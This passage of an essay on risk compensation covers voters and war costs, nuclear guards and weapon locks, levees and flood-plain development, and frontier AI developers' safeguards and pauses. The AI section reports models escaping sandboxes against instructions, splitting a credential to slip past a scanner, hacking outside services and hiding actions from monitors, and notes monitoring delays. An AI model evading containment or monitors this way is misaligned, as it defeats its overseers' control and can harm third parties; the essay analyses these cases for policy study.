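This calculation counts only clashes between the two states. A government that launches more attacks because no pilot is at risk may kill more people on the ground without putting any of its own forces in more danger.

### Voters who don't pay for the war

Drones are part of a longer shift from soldiers to expensive equipment. In *Democratic Militarism*, the political scientist Jonathan Caverley argues that this shift makes voters in democracies more willing to support wars, especially small ones against weak opponents. Fewer of their relatives are likely to die, and the average voter pays less than an equal share of the cost because the rich pay most of the taxes that buy the equipment.

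In a hypothetical country, three voters earn $20,000, $40,000 and $120,000. A proposed war would cost $900 and be worth $250 to each of them, or $750 in total. If they split the cost equally, each would pay $300 and all three would vote against the war. If they paid in proportion to income, they would owe $100, $200 and $600, and the first two would outvote the third. Without any voter misjudging the costs or benefits, a majority would then support a war that costs the country $150 more than it is worth.

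Caverley describes this as a form of moral hazard, which fits the part of his argument about taxes. The part about equipment replacing soldiers is closer to risk compensation, because such equipment makes a war less deadly for the country that fights it. Taxing everyone equally would remove the moral hazard, but voters would still have more reason to support wars in which fewer of their own soldiers died.

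France's war in Algeria shows how difficult it can be to separate reducing danger from shifting it to other people. Between 1955 and 1957, French troop numbers there grew two and a half times, while spending grew nearly eightfold. The army kept most of its conscripts away from the fighting and exempted much of the middle class. Local recruits made up 90 percent of the units that tried to pacify the countryside. Extra equipment may have prevented some deaths, but using Algerian recruits in place of French conscripts mainly changed who was in danger.

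Caverley also cites polls to show how little some wars affect voters. In 2011, after a decade of fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, half of Americans said the wars had made very little difference to their lives. He doubts some of the answers, since 56 percent of those polled claimed that a close friend or relative had served. Even if the answers are accurate, people who barely notice a war may be indifferent to it rather than in favour of it.

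He also points out that democracies took part in fewer than 15 percent of new military interventions between 1960 and 1989, but in 43 percent of new conflicts between 2000 and 2009. However, the number of democracies also grew considerably over that period, and the Cold War ended. *The Political Economy of Democratic Militarism*, an analysis of opinion surveys from several democracies, tests his theory more directly and reports that the answers fit its prediction about voters' relative wealth. This supports the moral hazard half of the argument but doesn't show that safer weapons made voters more willing to go to war.

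### Why more guards could mean less security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans wanted more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make a site less secure, and gave three reasons.

The first is common-mode failure, in which a backup makes the whole system fail. For example, an extra guard might be working for the thieves. Suppose each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a traitor, and a traitor always succeeds. With 10 guards, the chance of an inside theft is about 1 percent, and with 30 it is about 3 percent. If the extra guards cut the chance of a successful outside attack from 2 percent to 1 percent, the total risk still rises from about 3 percent to about 4 percent. This isn't risk compensation, because nobody has become less careful.

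The second reason is shirking. A guard who works alone and spots 90 percent of intruders misses one in ten. Two such guards, if independent, would miss only one in 100. But if each assumes that the other is watching and so spots only 65 percent, together they miss about 12 percent, which is worse than one guard alone. Their reduced vigilance offsets about 125 percent of the expected gain.

Sagan calls the third problem overcompensation, and it is the one that matches risk compensation. Managers who think that more guards have made a site secure may take risks they used to avoid, such as storing more bomb-grade material there or moving it more often. Unlike shirking by guards, overcompensation usually requires a decision by someone in charge.

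A break-in at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee may show how one protection can weaken another. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through several fences and reached a building that held highly enriched uranium. A guard inside heard them hammering on the wall and assumed it was maintenance work. The Energy Department's inspector general blamed poor responses to alarms, broken equipment and overreliance on temporary substitutes for it, among other failings. Patrols that stand in for a broken camera can make the repair seem less urgent. But the break-in didn't follow a safety gain at Y-12, and managers may simply have been slow to make repairs.

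In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), Sagan and Matthew Bunn, a nuclear-security specialist at Harvard, warn managers against relying on any single protective measure, so Sagan's argument isn't a case for thin defences. Whether extra guards help depends largely on how the site uses them. If guards in the earlier example had to work in pairs that checked each other, and only one traitor in ten succeeded, the risk of an inside theft would be 0.1 percent with 10 guards and 0.3 percent with 30. Adding guards would then cut the total risk from 2.1 percent to 1.3 percent.

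Navid Ghaffarzadegan turned Sagan's argument into a computer simulation in *How a System Backfires* (2008), and the results supported two of the three hypotheses. A simulation can show that an effect would be large enough to matter under certain assumptions, but not how often real guards shirk or real managers overcompensate. Nuclear sites keep many of the relevant records secret, but they test their guards with mock attacks. They could compare how quickly the same guards respond when they know a second team is on duty and when they think they are alone.

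### Locks on nuclear weapons

Sagan also warned that new nuclear powers might adopt riskier practices if the United States gave them better technology for keeping their weapons safe. Suppose a country stores its warheads apart from its missiles because it fears an accident or a rogue officer. If it had electronic locks that block anyone without the code, its generals could argue for keeping the warheads mounted and ready. The locks would make a stolen or mishandled weapon harder to use, but they wouldn't prevent a mistaken order from someone who had the code.

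The United States has used such locks, known as permissive action links, since the early 1960s. If Sagan's concern applied there, the locks would probably have led the military to move weapons to more exposed places or keep them on higher alert.

In Europe, the risky practice came before the safeguard. When members of Congress toured NATO bases in late 1960, they found American nuclear bombs loaded on allied planes, with little more than a single American sentry to stop anyone from taking off with them. Partly in response, President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe in June 1962. The number of American nuclear weapons there kept rising, to a peak of about 7,300 in 1971. But the build-up was well under way before Kennedy's order, and military planners had other reasons for it, above all the size of the Soviet army, so the rise doesn't show that the locks made officials comfortable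 with larger deployments.

The locks may instead have let the government keep a practice it would otherwise have had to give up. Members of Congress were alarmed by what they had seen, and without a technical solution they might have pressed for fewer weapons in allied hands. Keeping a risk that would otherwise have been reduced is also a form of compensation, but it is hard to prove because the deployments look the same whether or not the locks preserved them.

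The Navy's experience counts against a strong link between locks and deployment. Its missile submarines, the most mobile part of the arsenal, patrolled throughout the Cold War without such locks on their warheads. The Navy relied instead on procedures that required several officers to act together.

Some locks may also have given little protection. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said in 2004 that the Air Force had for years set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, so that the codes wouldn't delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, Air Force officers had defeated the safeguard from the start, and its failure to reduce risk wouldn't be evidence for or against compensation.

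There is no clear American case in which commanders moved weapons somewhere new because they had locks, and no new nuclear state is on record as having received locks from Washington. The best-known opportunity to share them was with Pakistan. David Sanger and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its arsenal but had decided against sharing permissive action links. The obstacles they described were legal limits, secrecy and Pakistani suspicion of American equipment, rather than a fear that Pakistan would use the extra safety to keep its weapons on higher alert.

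## Levees and building on flood plains

A levee is an earth bank or wall that keeps a river or the sea off low ground. Researchers use the term "levee effect" for the building that follows once such ground seems safe. It increases exposure, the amount of property on the flood plain, so a flood that gets past the levee can do more damage than it would have before. This building is easier to observe than risk-taking by armies and nuclear agencies, which keep many of their records secret, because anyone can count the houses behind a levee.

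### White's account of flood losses

Later writers credit the idea that levees encourage building on flood plains to the geographer Gilbert White. In *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945), he wrote that floods are acts of God but "flood losses are largely acts of man". He estimated that floods cost the United States at least $75 million a year in property damage, mostly because people had moved into the natural paths of rivers. Federal engineers asked only whether a levee or dam would prevent more damage than it cost. White wanted them to compare levees and dams with other responses, such as moving goods out of the way, altering buildings or leaving the land undeveloped.

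His claims about levees were more cautious than his reputation suggests. He thought levees apparently did not cause major changes in how cities used land. He warned that a levee brings the maximum loss if water goes over the top. He also thought reservoirs and channel works might attract enough building to raise average annual losses, though he called the evidence for this "meager". He counted New Orleans, where people went about their business below a swollen Mississippi, among the wise adjustments to floods.

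White also described how protection could be lost without any new development on the flood plain. Along the Illinois and Yazoo rivers, neighbouring districts built competing levees that squeezed the water into a narrower channel and raised floods by several feet. Each levee cancelled part of the others' benefit. An estimate of the offset based on flood damage alone would include this loss, although nobody had moved closer to the river.

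In 1958 White and his colleagues published a study of building on urban flood plains. According to Resources' *The Rush to Build Below the Flood Marks*, they found that average annual losses had kept rising despite $4 billion of federal spending on flood protection since 1936. Developers were building before work on newly announced flood protection projects had begun. The researchers called the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds federal flood defences, one of the country's major real estate developers. The rising losses are weak evidence by themselves, because the whole country was growing and losses might have risen faster without the $4 billion.

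### How fewer floods can mean larger losses

A levee stops the small floods that used to remind people that the river could flood. After some years without a flood, the council approves new housing and people buy it. The value of property on the flood plain grows, and when a rare large flood gets past the levee, it ruins more homes than it would have before the levee was built.

Suppose a town has 1,000 houses on its flood plain. A small flood comes about one year in ten and does $10,000 of damage to each house. A large one comes one year in 100 and does $100,000 of damage to each. Each kind costs the town an average of $1 million a year. The town then builds a levee that stops every small flood but no large ones, and the council allows 1,500 more houses.

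| Situation | Houses | Yearly chance of a damaging flood | Expected loss per year | Loss in a large flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No levee | 1,000 | 11% | $2 million | $100 million |
| Levee, no new houses | 1,000 | 1% | $1 million | $100 million |
| Levee, 1,500 new houses | 2,500 | 1% | $2.5 million | $250 million |

The levee should have reduced the expected loss by $1 million a year, but the loss has risen by $500,000, so the offset is 150 percent. With 1,000 new houses, the offset would have been 100 percent. If water coming over a levee were faster and deeper and did $150,000 of damage to each house, only about 330 new houses would have cancelled the gain. In the original example, each household is still safer than before, since its expected loss has fallen from $2,000 a year to $1,000.

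These figures assume that nobody would have built the new houses without the levee. If all 1,500 would have been built anyway, the expected loss without a levee would have reached $5 million, and the levee halved it with no offset. If 1,000 would have been built anyway and the levee attracted the other 500, the offset is 25 percent. For the same total of 2,500 houses, the offset can therefore range from zero to very large, depending on how many of the new ones the levee attracted.

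### New Orleans before Katrina

Congress authorized a large system of levees and barriers around New Orleans in 1965, after Hurricane Betsy flooded the eastern part of the city. Forty years later, Hurricane Katrina killed more than 1,800 people and caused over $200 billion in damage along the Louisiana and Mississippi coast, according to *New Orleans, Louisiana, and Resilience after Katrina* (Beatley, 2009).

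In *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy*, the planning scholar Raymond Burby (2006) explained the losses from Katrina by two paradoxes. In the "safe development paradox", the federal government increases the potential for a catastrophe by trying to make dangerous areas safer. In the "local government paradox", local officials do too little to limit the danger, although their own citizens suffer most. Burby noted that New Orleans's last plan before Katrina did not mention the city's flood hazard.

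Beatley quotes Burby as saying that existing property accounted for only 21 percent of the benefits the Corps used to justify the project. The other 79 percent was to come from development that the levees would make feasible. If those figures are right, a federal agency planned from the start for people to build on the newly protected land.

An earlier audit supports a different reading of the same percentages. *Cost, Schedule, And Performance Problems Of The Lake Pontchartrain And Vicinity, Louisiana* (1976), by Congress's auditors at GAO, reports that the Corps considered the future development inevitable with or without the project, except in St. Charles Parish. If so, the levees would mostly protect houses that would have been built anyway, as in the version of the example with no offset. The Corps may have been wrong, since people might have stayed off land that kept flooding. But the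 79 percent isn't evidence that the levees attracted the building.

Sometimes houses were built before the levees that protect them. The auditors report that the Corps moved one barrier, which brought 1,533 acres of newly developed residential land inside the protected area. It also extended another levee at the request of local groups, adding about 18,800 acres. A map of the finished system would show houses behind levees in both places, but not which had led to the other.

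Building also made the project easier to justify, because more houses meant more damage for the levees to prevent. In its briefing notes for budget testimony, *Data for Testifying Officers on FY 1978 Civil Works Budget* (1977), the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers reported benefits worth 13.5 times the costs and gave "added development in the project area" as one reason the benefits had grown.

Katrina's death toll and damage can't be used to measure the levee effect, because the flood protection was unfinished. The Corps had designed the system for a hurricane expected once in 200 to 300 years. But in early 2005 it did not expect to finish until 2015, according to GAO's *Army Corps of Engineers*, and people had begun to question whether the system could withstand a storm stronger than Category 3. Levees and floodwalls broke during Katrina. Residents had relied on protection that was weaker than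 they believed, so some of the losses would have occurred even if the levees had not encouraged anyone to build there.

### Measuring development after a levee

Auerswald, Moyle and colleagues (2019) called the levee effect "well-documented" in *Socio-economic and ecological trade-offs of flood management*. Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023) said in *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management* that the link between levees and development remained poorly quantified. There were many examples of building behind levees, but few estimates of how much building there would have been without them.

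Ding and colleagues combined the locations and construction dates of thousands of American levee systems with about 70 years of annual land-cover maps. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, their own account of the work on Springer Nature Communities, describes how they lined up the systems by construction year and measured how fast urban land grew before and after, both on the protected flood plains and in the surrounding counties. Urban growth sped up more on the flood plains than in the counties, and the difference was larger in the central and western United States.

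For example, suppose a town behind a levee used to add 1 square kilometre of urban land a year and now adds 1.5, while growth in its county has sped up by 20 percent. If the town had kept pace with the county, it would now add 1.2 square kilometres a year. The other 0.3, a fifth of the new urban land, is associated with the levee.

This is better evidence than a count of houses, but it can't prove that levees caused the extra growth, because a town that is about to expand towards the river may ask for a levee first. In some counties, urban growth slowed after the levee went up. Ding and colleagues interpret the overall acceleration as a change in how people perceived flood risk. But land-cover maps can't show what people believed, and a well-informed buyer would also be more willing to build on land that floods less often.

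The maps also don't show how much a flood would cost. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that a better definition of the levee effect would include the risk itself. Longenecker (2019), in *Evaluating the effects of induced development on flood hazards and losses*, came closer by using tax records of residential property in eight American cities. He compared changes in property values behind levees with changes on land that had no levee and lay outside the flood plain. Levees were associated with an increase in the value of homes at risk of flooding. Some of that increase could come from existing homes that became more valuable once a levee protected them, rather than from new construction.

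Neither study calculates how much of a levee's benefit is offset by extra building, which would require estimating the flood damage expected with the levee but without that building. The evidence therefore supports the claim that levees encourage development, but it doesn't establish that American levees have generally increased total losses.

### Who decides and who pays

The federal government usually pays for most of a large levee, a local government decides what people may build behind it, and households decide whether to live there. In New Orleans the federal share was 70 percent. GAO doubted that local governments would ever pay the remaining 30 percent, because the law let them postpone much of it until 1991 and the law's author had promised to try to cancel the debt. A local government in that position can gain homes and taxpayers from protection it hardly pays for.

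The council's decision is the closest parallel to a factory manager who raises the quota because the workers have better gloves. Showing risk compensation by a council would require records that it approved housing because a levee had reduced the risk. Land-cover maps and tax records don't contain its reasons. New Orleans's city plan doesn't mention flooding, which might suggest that officials never considered it when they approved a development. If so, they were neglecting the risk rather than trading some safety for growth.

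Disaster aid and cheap insurance add moral hazard because they let households and councils pass flood losses on to others. White argued that public relief encourages people to move onto flood plains by bearing part of the cost. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, makes a similar argument about New Orleans and adds that public flood protection can give people a false impression of safety. People could misjudge the risk in this way even if every household paid for its own losses.

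In the example, a household's expected flood loss fell from $2,000 a year to $1,000 when the town built its levee. The table shows how much more a site must be worth to a household each year than the next best place to live before the household will build there.

| Who pays for flood damage | Before the levee | After the levee |
|---|---|---|
| The household pays all of it | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| The household pays a fifth and taxpayers the rest | $400 | $200 |

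If households pay for all the damage, the levee attracts those that value the site at $1,000 to $2,000 a year, which is at least as much as the expected damage. If taxpayers cover four-fifths of the damage, the levee attracts households that value the site at only $200 to $400 a year. Each new house still adds $1,000 a year in expected damage, so the aid causes the country to lose $600 to $800 a year on each one.

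Insurance can discourage risk-taking if premiums reflect the risk. White favoured a national flood insurance system with risk-based premiums because it would make owners more aware of the hazard and encourage them to leave sites that weren't worth the cost. Petrol stations responded similarly when private insurers began charging more for leak-prone tanks.

The United States now has a National Flood Insurance Program, run by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). But Longenecker points out that once FEMA accredits a levee, owners behind it no longer have to buy flood insurance. Those who drop their policies bear more of the loss themselves, which reduces moral hazard unless they expect disaster aid. They also stop getting a yearly bill that reminds them of their flood risk. Burby proposed insuring whole communities instead of individuals, which would give the council that approves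 new houses a reason to consider the premium.

### When development is the purpose

A city that builds behind its levee may be using it as intended. White himself counted more productive use of the land as a benefit of flood protection, along with preventing damage. After a disastrous flood in 1913, towns in Ohio's Miami Valley built protection that let a business district rebuild and expand on the flood plain. In the example, suppose each of the 1,500 new households valued its site at $3,000 a year more than the next best place. Together they would gain $4.5 million a year, while the expected damage to their homes would be $1.5 million. The levee could therefore be a good investment even though the town's flood losses would be higher than before it was built.

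Louisiana's Coastal Protection and Restoration Authority (2025) simulated a storm like Hurricane Isaac with and without the state's flood-protection investments, and concluded that large projects to reduce coastal risk are achievable and economically justified. For Greater New Orleans, the simulation of current conditions included rain and water coming over the levees but not a levee breaking, which matches what happened in Isaac. The simulation therefore shows the protection working and gives little information about a storm that breaks it, which is when extra building would cost most.

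White and his colleagues suggested in 1958 that new building on a flood plain may be warranted if it doesn't increase the danger to others and the occupants realize the risk. The second condition is hard to meet after years without a flood. Claims Journal (2009) reported that better levees would spur development on the West Bank of New Orleans, where large areas were still pasture, woods and wetlands. In the same article, Roy Dokka of Louisiana State University warned that a very large storm could flood up to 70 percent of the West Bank. Whether the new development there is a mistake depends partly on whether buyers know about the flood risk and would pay for the damage.

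Governments can also limit building on the land they protect. Ding and colleagues found signs that the levee effect in the United States had gradually reversed, which they attribute to regulation and legislation. The timing fits that explanation, but the reversal may also have happened because the best sites behind older levees had filled up. Burby argued that local governments can reduce disaster losses by preparing comprehensive plans that take hazards into account.

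In the Miami Valley, the conservancy district owned the land behind its dams and had to keep it clear so that floodwater could collect there. It rented the fields to farmers, who put their permanent buildings above the highest possible water level and paid no rent in years when the land was too wet to farm. On the lower Mississippi, the federal government let similar land stay privately owned and paid the owners for the right to flood it. The owners didn't pass the money on to their sharecroppers, who, White reports, were no better prepared for a flood than if the government had paid nothing. The government used one of these floodways, at Birds Point in Missouri, in 1937.

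## Frontier AI developers

Safety research could lead frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to build or release systems they would otherwise have held back. Levees had a similar effect when they encouraged people to build on land they might otherwise have avoided. Trammell's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they rated highly. This makes the model more reliable, so a company may feel comfortable releasing a more capable and possibly more dangerous model.

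Trammell presents this as a possibility and doesn't cite a company that made a decision for this reason. He also distinguishes it from the claim that human feedback helped companies develop more advanced models in the first place. The distinction is hard to apply in practice because a model that follows instructions is both safer and easier to sell. A company with no interest in safety would probably have adopted human feedback too.

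### Whether developers were holding back

When Trammell published his model in 2024, a reader objected that AI developers showed little "meaningful restraint". Companies that already build and release almost everything they can have little room to take more risk in response to a new safeguard, so it keeps nearly all of its benefit. Trammell agreed that safety concerns weren't holding developers back much at the time, but he thought this could well change if companies could build systems that promised enormous benefits but carried large risks.

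How much of a safety gain a company can offset is limited by how much capability it was holding back because of risk. Suppose harm rises in proportion to the capability a company deploys, and a new safeguard halves the harm from each unit. A company that deploys nine units, and would deploy ten if nothing could go wrong, can offset at most 11 percent of the gain. If it had been deploying only two of those ten units, it could offset up to 400 percent.

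Developers held back more in 2026, as the table shows.

| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Employees' access to a model built for long tasks | Until it had added monitoring |
| OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run of one type | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days from 20 September |
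| OpenAI | Parts of the development and release of Astra, a new model | Several weeks |
| Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks |

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), by ChatGPT maker OpenAI, describes a two-week pause and says that stricter security had caused "great cost and delays" to the company's research. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Anthropic, which makes Claude, delayed its next model to strengthen security and alignment (the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend).

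These delays make the objection weaker than it was in 2024, but they don't overturn it. The two-week and 11-day pauses total 25 days, about 7 percent of a year. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued during the August pause. Trammell's model predicts strong compensation when a company is far below the level it would choose if safety were no concern, and a delay of a few weeks doesn't put a company that far below it.

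It's also unclear how long the restraint will last. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* warned in August that commercial pressure might end it. OpenAI restarted the large run ten days after announcing the pause, although it had added security requirements by then.

### Wider use after a new safeguard

The best-described case of a safeguard followed by wider use took place inside OpenAI, which had built a model that could work on one problem for a very long time and given some employees access to it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model's persistence caused trouble. In one test, employees told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, while the task's instructions said to post them on a public website. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an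 hour finding a way out of its sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain it, and posted the results publicly.

In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential. The model split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them while its program was running, so the complete credential never passed through the scanner.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these failures. It trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. To check the changes, it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. These included an attempt to get into other employees' computers. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported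 no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

OpenAI increased access again because a safeguard had improved, which meets the second of the three tests for risk compensation. But it describes access as limited before and after the pause, so employees may have returned to their earlier use with better protection. It does not say how many people used the model, for how long, or on what tasks. If ten employees had used it before and 100 afterwards, the extra use could have offset some or all of the safety gain.

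OpenAI now plans for this kind of exchange between safeguards and risk at every stage of development. Under its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, the company relies on sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and further protection after public release. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the policy, explains that the risk rises with internal use because employees can let the model reach the internet, Slack and the company's code. OpenAI then depends more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring. The company also requires safety cases, written arguments that a system is safe enough to proceed, and says they slow releases but give it more confidence to go ahead.

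OpenAI took the same approach when releasing Astra. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that the new model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. A model is at that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. The framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, said the company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. Only a small group of testers would initially get access to the model's advanced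 cybersecurity abilities.

In June, Anthropic had released one model with two levels of safeguards, as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote in the system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Comparing misuse of the two versions is useful because they have the same underlying ability, though any difference could still come from who uses each one.

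### When a conditional release would be an offset

When a company releases a model only after adding safeguards, whether it has offset their benefit depends on what it would have done without them. Suppose that, without a safeguard, a model would cause ten serious incidents a year if everyone could use it and one if only a few customers could. The company adds a safeguard that prevents 80 percent of incidents at any level of use, then releases the model to everyone. The model would then cause two incidents a year, which is eight fewer than if the company had released it to everyone without the safeguard, but one more than if it had limited access to a few customers.

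| What the company would have done without the safeguard | Incidents in that case | Incidents after the release | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released the model to everyone | 10 | 2 | None |
| Given access to a few customers | 1 | 2 | 225% |
| Kept the model unreleased | 0 | 2 | Undefined |

If the company would not have released the model without the safeguard, there was no harm for the safeguard to reduce, so the offset is undefined. The safeguard led to a release that added two incidents a year. The release may still be worthwhile if the model is useful enough, just as a town may gain from building behind its levee.

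OpenAI's framework suggests that Astra belongs in this category, since the company says it would not have released the model without stronger safeguards, which would make the release a response to them. But OpenAI already wanted to release Astra and built the safeguards to satisfy its own rule, much as BP offered a longer cement plug to get permission to set it deeper. Nobody has published an estimate of the net effect on risk, which would also have to count the attacks that Astra helps defenders prevent.

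OpenAI's test results could be a starting point for estimating how much a model's added capability offsets its better safeguards. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse 41 percent of requests, compared with 8.5 percent for Astra. Astra is also much better at exploiting security flaws. If each request that got through did three times as much harm with Astra as with Sol, the extra capability would offset 52 percent of the gain from better refusals. At about 4.8 times the harm, it would offset the entire gain.

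This calculation ignores that real attackers choose their requests and can try again, and that OpenAI has other safeguards besides refusals. It also assumes that OpenAI could have given Sol the same refusal rate, and that it released a more capable model because refusals had improved. A better study would begin before anyone knew whether a safeguard worked. The company could write down what access to a model it would allow if the safeguard passed its tests and what it would allow if the safeguard failed, then leave both plans with an outside evaluator. The difference between the plans would show how much the company's conduct depended on the safeguard.

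Employees who know that a monitor can pause the work of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) may feel they can leave it running overnight. Developers could test for this effect in their internal use with an experiment. OpenAI, for example, could give its monitor to a randomly chosen half of its research teams, then compare how long the teams in each half let agents work without a person checking and what access they give the agents.

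### Pauses after bad news

OpenAI's August pause came after its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services that Fortune doesn't name. OpenAI had deliberately lowered the models' safeguards for the tests, The Next Web notes, so containment depended on the test environment. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack.

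Testers have a good reason to lower safeguards, because they can't properly measure how well a model can attack if it refuses to try. OpenAI's decision to lower them would count as risk compensation if it removed more safeguards, or tested more capable models, because it trusted its sandbox. Its published accounts don't establish whether it did. According to ITHome, OpenAI concluded from the incident that it could not rely on sandboxes alone.

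After the attack, OpenAI stopped using its most advanced models in its research systems for any work that could execute code or reach the internet, then resumed tasks one at a time. It also expanded its monitoring, which had covered only the work it considered most dangerous. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used to run the monitored models.

On 20 September another research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI halted its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's account, in which the agents found previously unknown flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it fixed the problems, and it resumed training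 on 1 October.

METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

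OpenAI reduced its activity after learning that its safeguards were weaker than it thought, so the pauses are not risk compensation. They do support the part of the theory that says a developer's activity depends on how safe it believes it is. A company that slows down after bad news about its safeguards might also speed up after good news, or it might only return to its original plans, without exceeding them, once it has fixed the problem. To tell which happened, one would need to compare the sizes of the training runs OpenAI planned before September with the sizes of those it ran afterwards, allowing for the growth it would have planned anyway.

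One of the new safeguards could easily lead managers to overestimate their protection. ITHome reports that OpenAI built a "Control Room" that can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order, but someone has to give the order first. In August, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work. If those times still apply, an agent could keep acting for about an hour, and a manager who allowed riskier experiments because of the 35-second figure would be underestimating that delay.

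### Commitments, rivals and release thresholds

Anthropic changed its rules for a different reason. A new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages the risks of more capable models, took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that it dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

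Anthropic's looser policy resembles what happened in the American metal mines when prices rose. It isn't risk compensation, because no new safeguard had made Anthropic's models safer. In Trammell's model, it is closer to a fall in k, the value of holding back, because a pause protects nobody if a rival builds the same dangerous system a month later. That argument is reasonable for one company, but it gives every company without a clear lead a reason to continue. Anthropic still showed some restraint under the looser policy, later delaying its next model by at least six weeks.

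OpenAI has proposed shared rules partly to deal with this problem. *People must remain in control of the future*, which it published on 30 November 2026, says the September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that the company often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. It proposes capability thresholds that developers could pass only after showing they had sufficient safeguards. It favours measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. To pass the first threshold, a company would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model.

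Under the proposal, limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people can also change as confidence in safety techniques grows. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) that the limits "can increase over time". This is the most explicit statement by a developer that better safety should lead to more capable systems. Nobody has yet raised a limit under such a rule, so the statement isn't evidence of an offset.

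As in aviation and nuclear power, the wording of the rule would determine how much of each safety gain developers could offset. OpenAI's version refers to confidence, which can grow without any improvement in safety. After several years without a serious incident, developers might feel confident enough to raise the limit even if their safeguards were no better. Such drift would be hard to distinguish from a justified increase unless the rule specified what evidence developers needed to support their confidence.

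### Drift inside AI companies

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are already drifting toward unsafe practices. Its title comes from Vaughan's work on the Space Shuttle. Drawing on earlier research and on the Challenger disaster, the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the paper identifies four causes of drift: pressure to produce, false reassurance from past success, organizational structures that keep warnings from reaching decision-makers, and oversight that loses its independence.

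Boeing is Barkett and colleagues' clearest example of weak oversight. The company added software that pushed the plane's nose down, then made the software more powerful while it relied on a single sensor. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for the government regulator, whose managers overruled their own engineers. Barkett and colleagues see a parallel in AI companies that write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies, and conclude that a company can complete every required safety process and still cause a disaster.

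Barkett and colleagues' account of the causes is plausible, and some events at OpenAI fit it. For example, OpenAI's existing tests missed the behavior of the long-running model, so a good result on them would have given false reassurance. But all three historical cases ended in disaster, and Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that such cases show how drift works, not how often it leads to failure. A fair test of their account would include organizations that faced the same pressures and avoided disaster.

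They also don't measure a shrinking safety margin at any AI company. Evidence equivalent to the Shuttle's O-ring records would show a company accepting progressively worse results on the same test over a series of releases. OpenAI's published figures for Astra show an improvement. In a test modelled on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56 percent of trials, while Astra never did. The pauses also don't fit a simple account in which each anomaly comes to be accepted as normal. But they may show only that a dramatic failure can interrupt drift, since the July attack affected other companies and was hard to ignore.

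Barkett and colleagues recommend safety teams that product managers can't overrule, written replies to safety objections, outside investigations, and evidence for each new model that doesn't depend on the success of earlier ones. These measures could reduce drift even if risk compensation is small. Requiring new evidence would also help counter compensation, because a company would have to test whether an old safeguard still worked on a more capable model.

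### Whether competition and safety research reduce the risk

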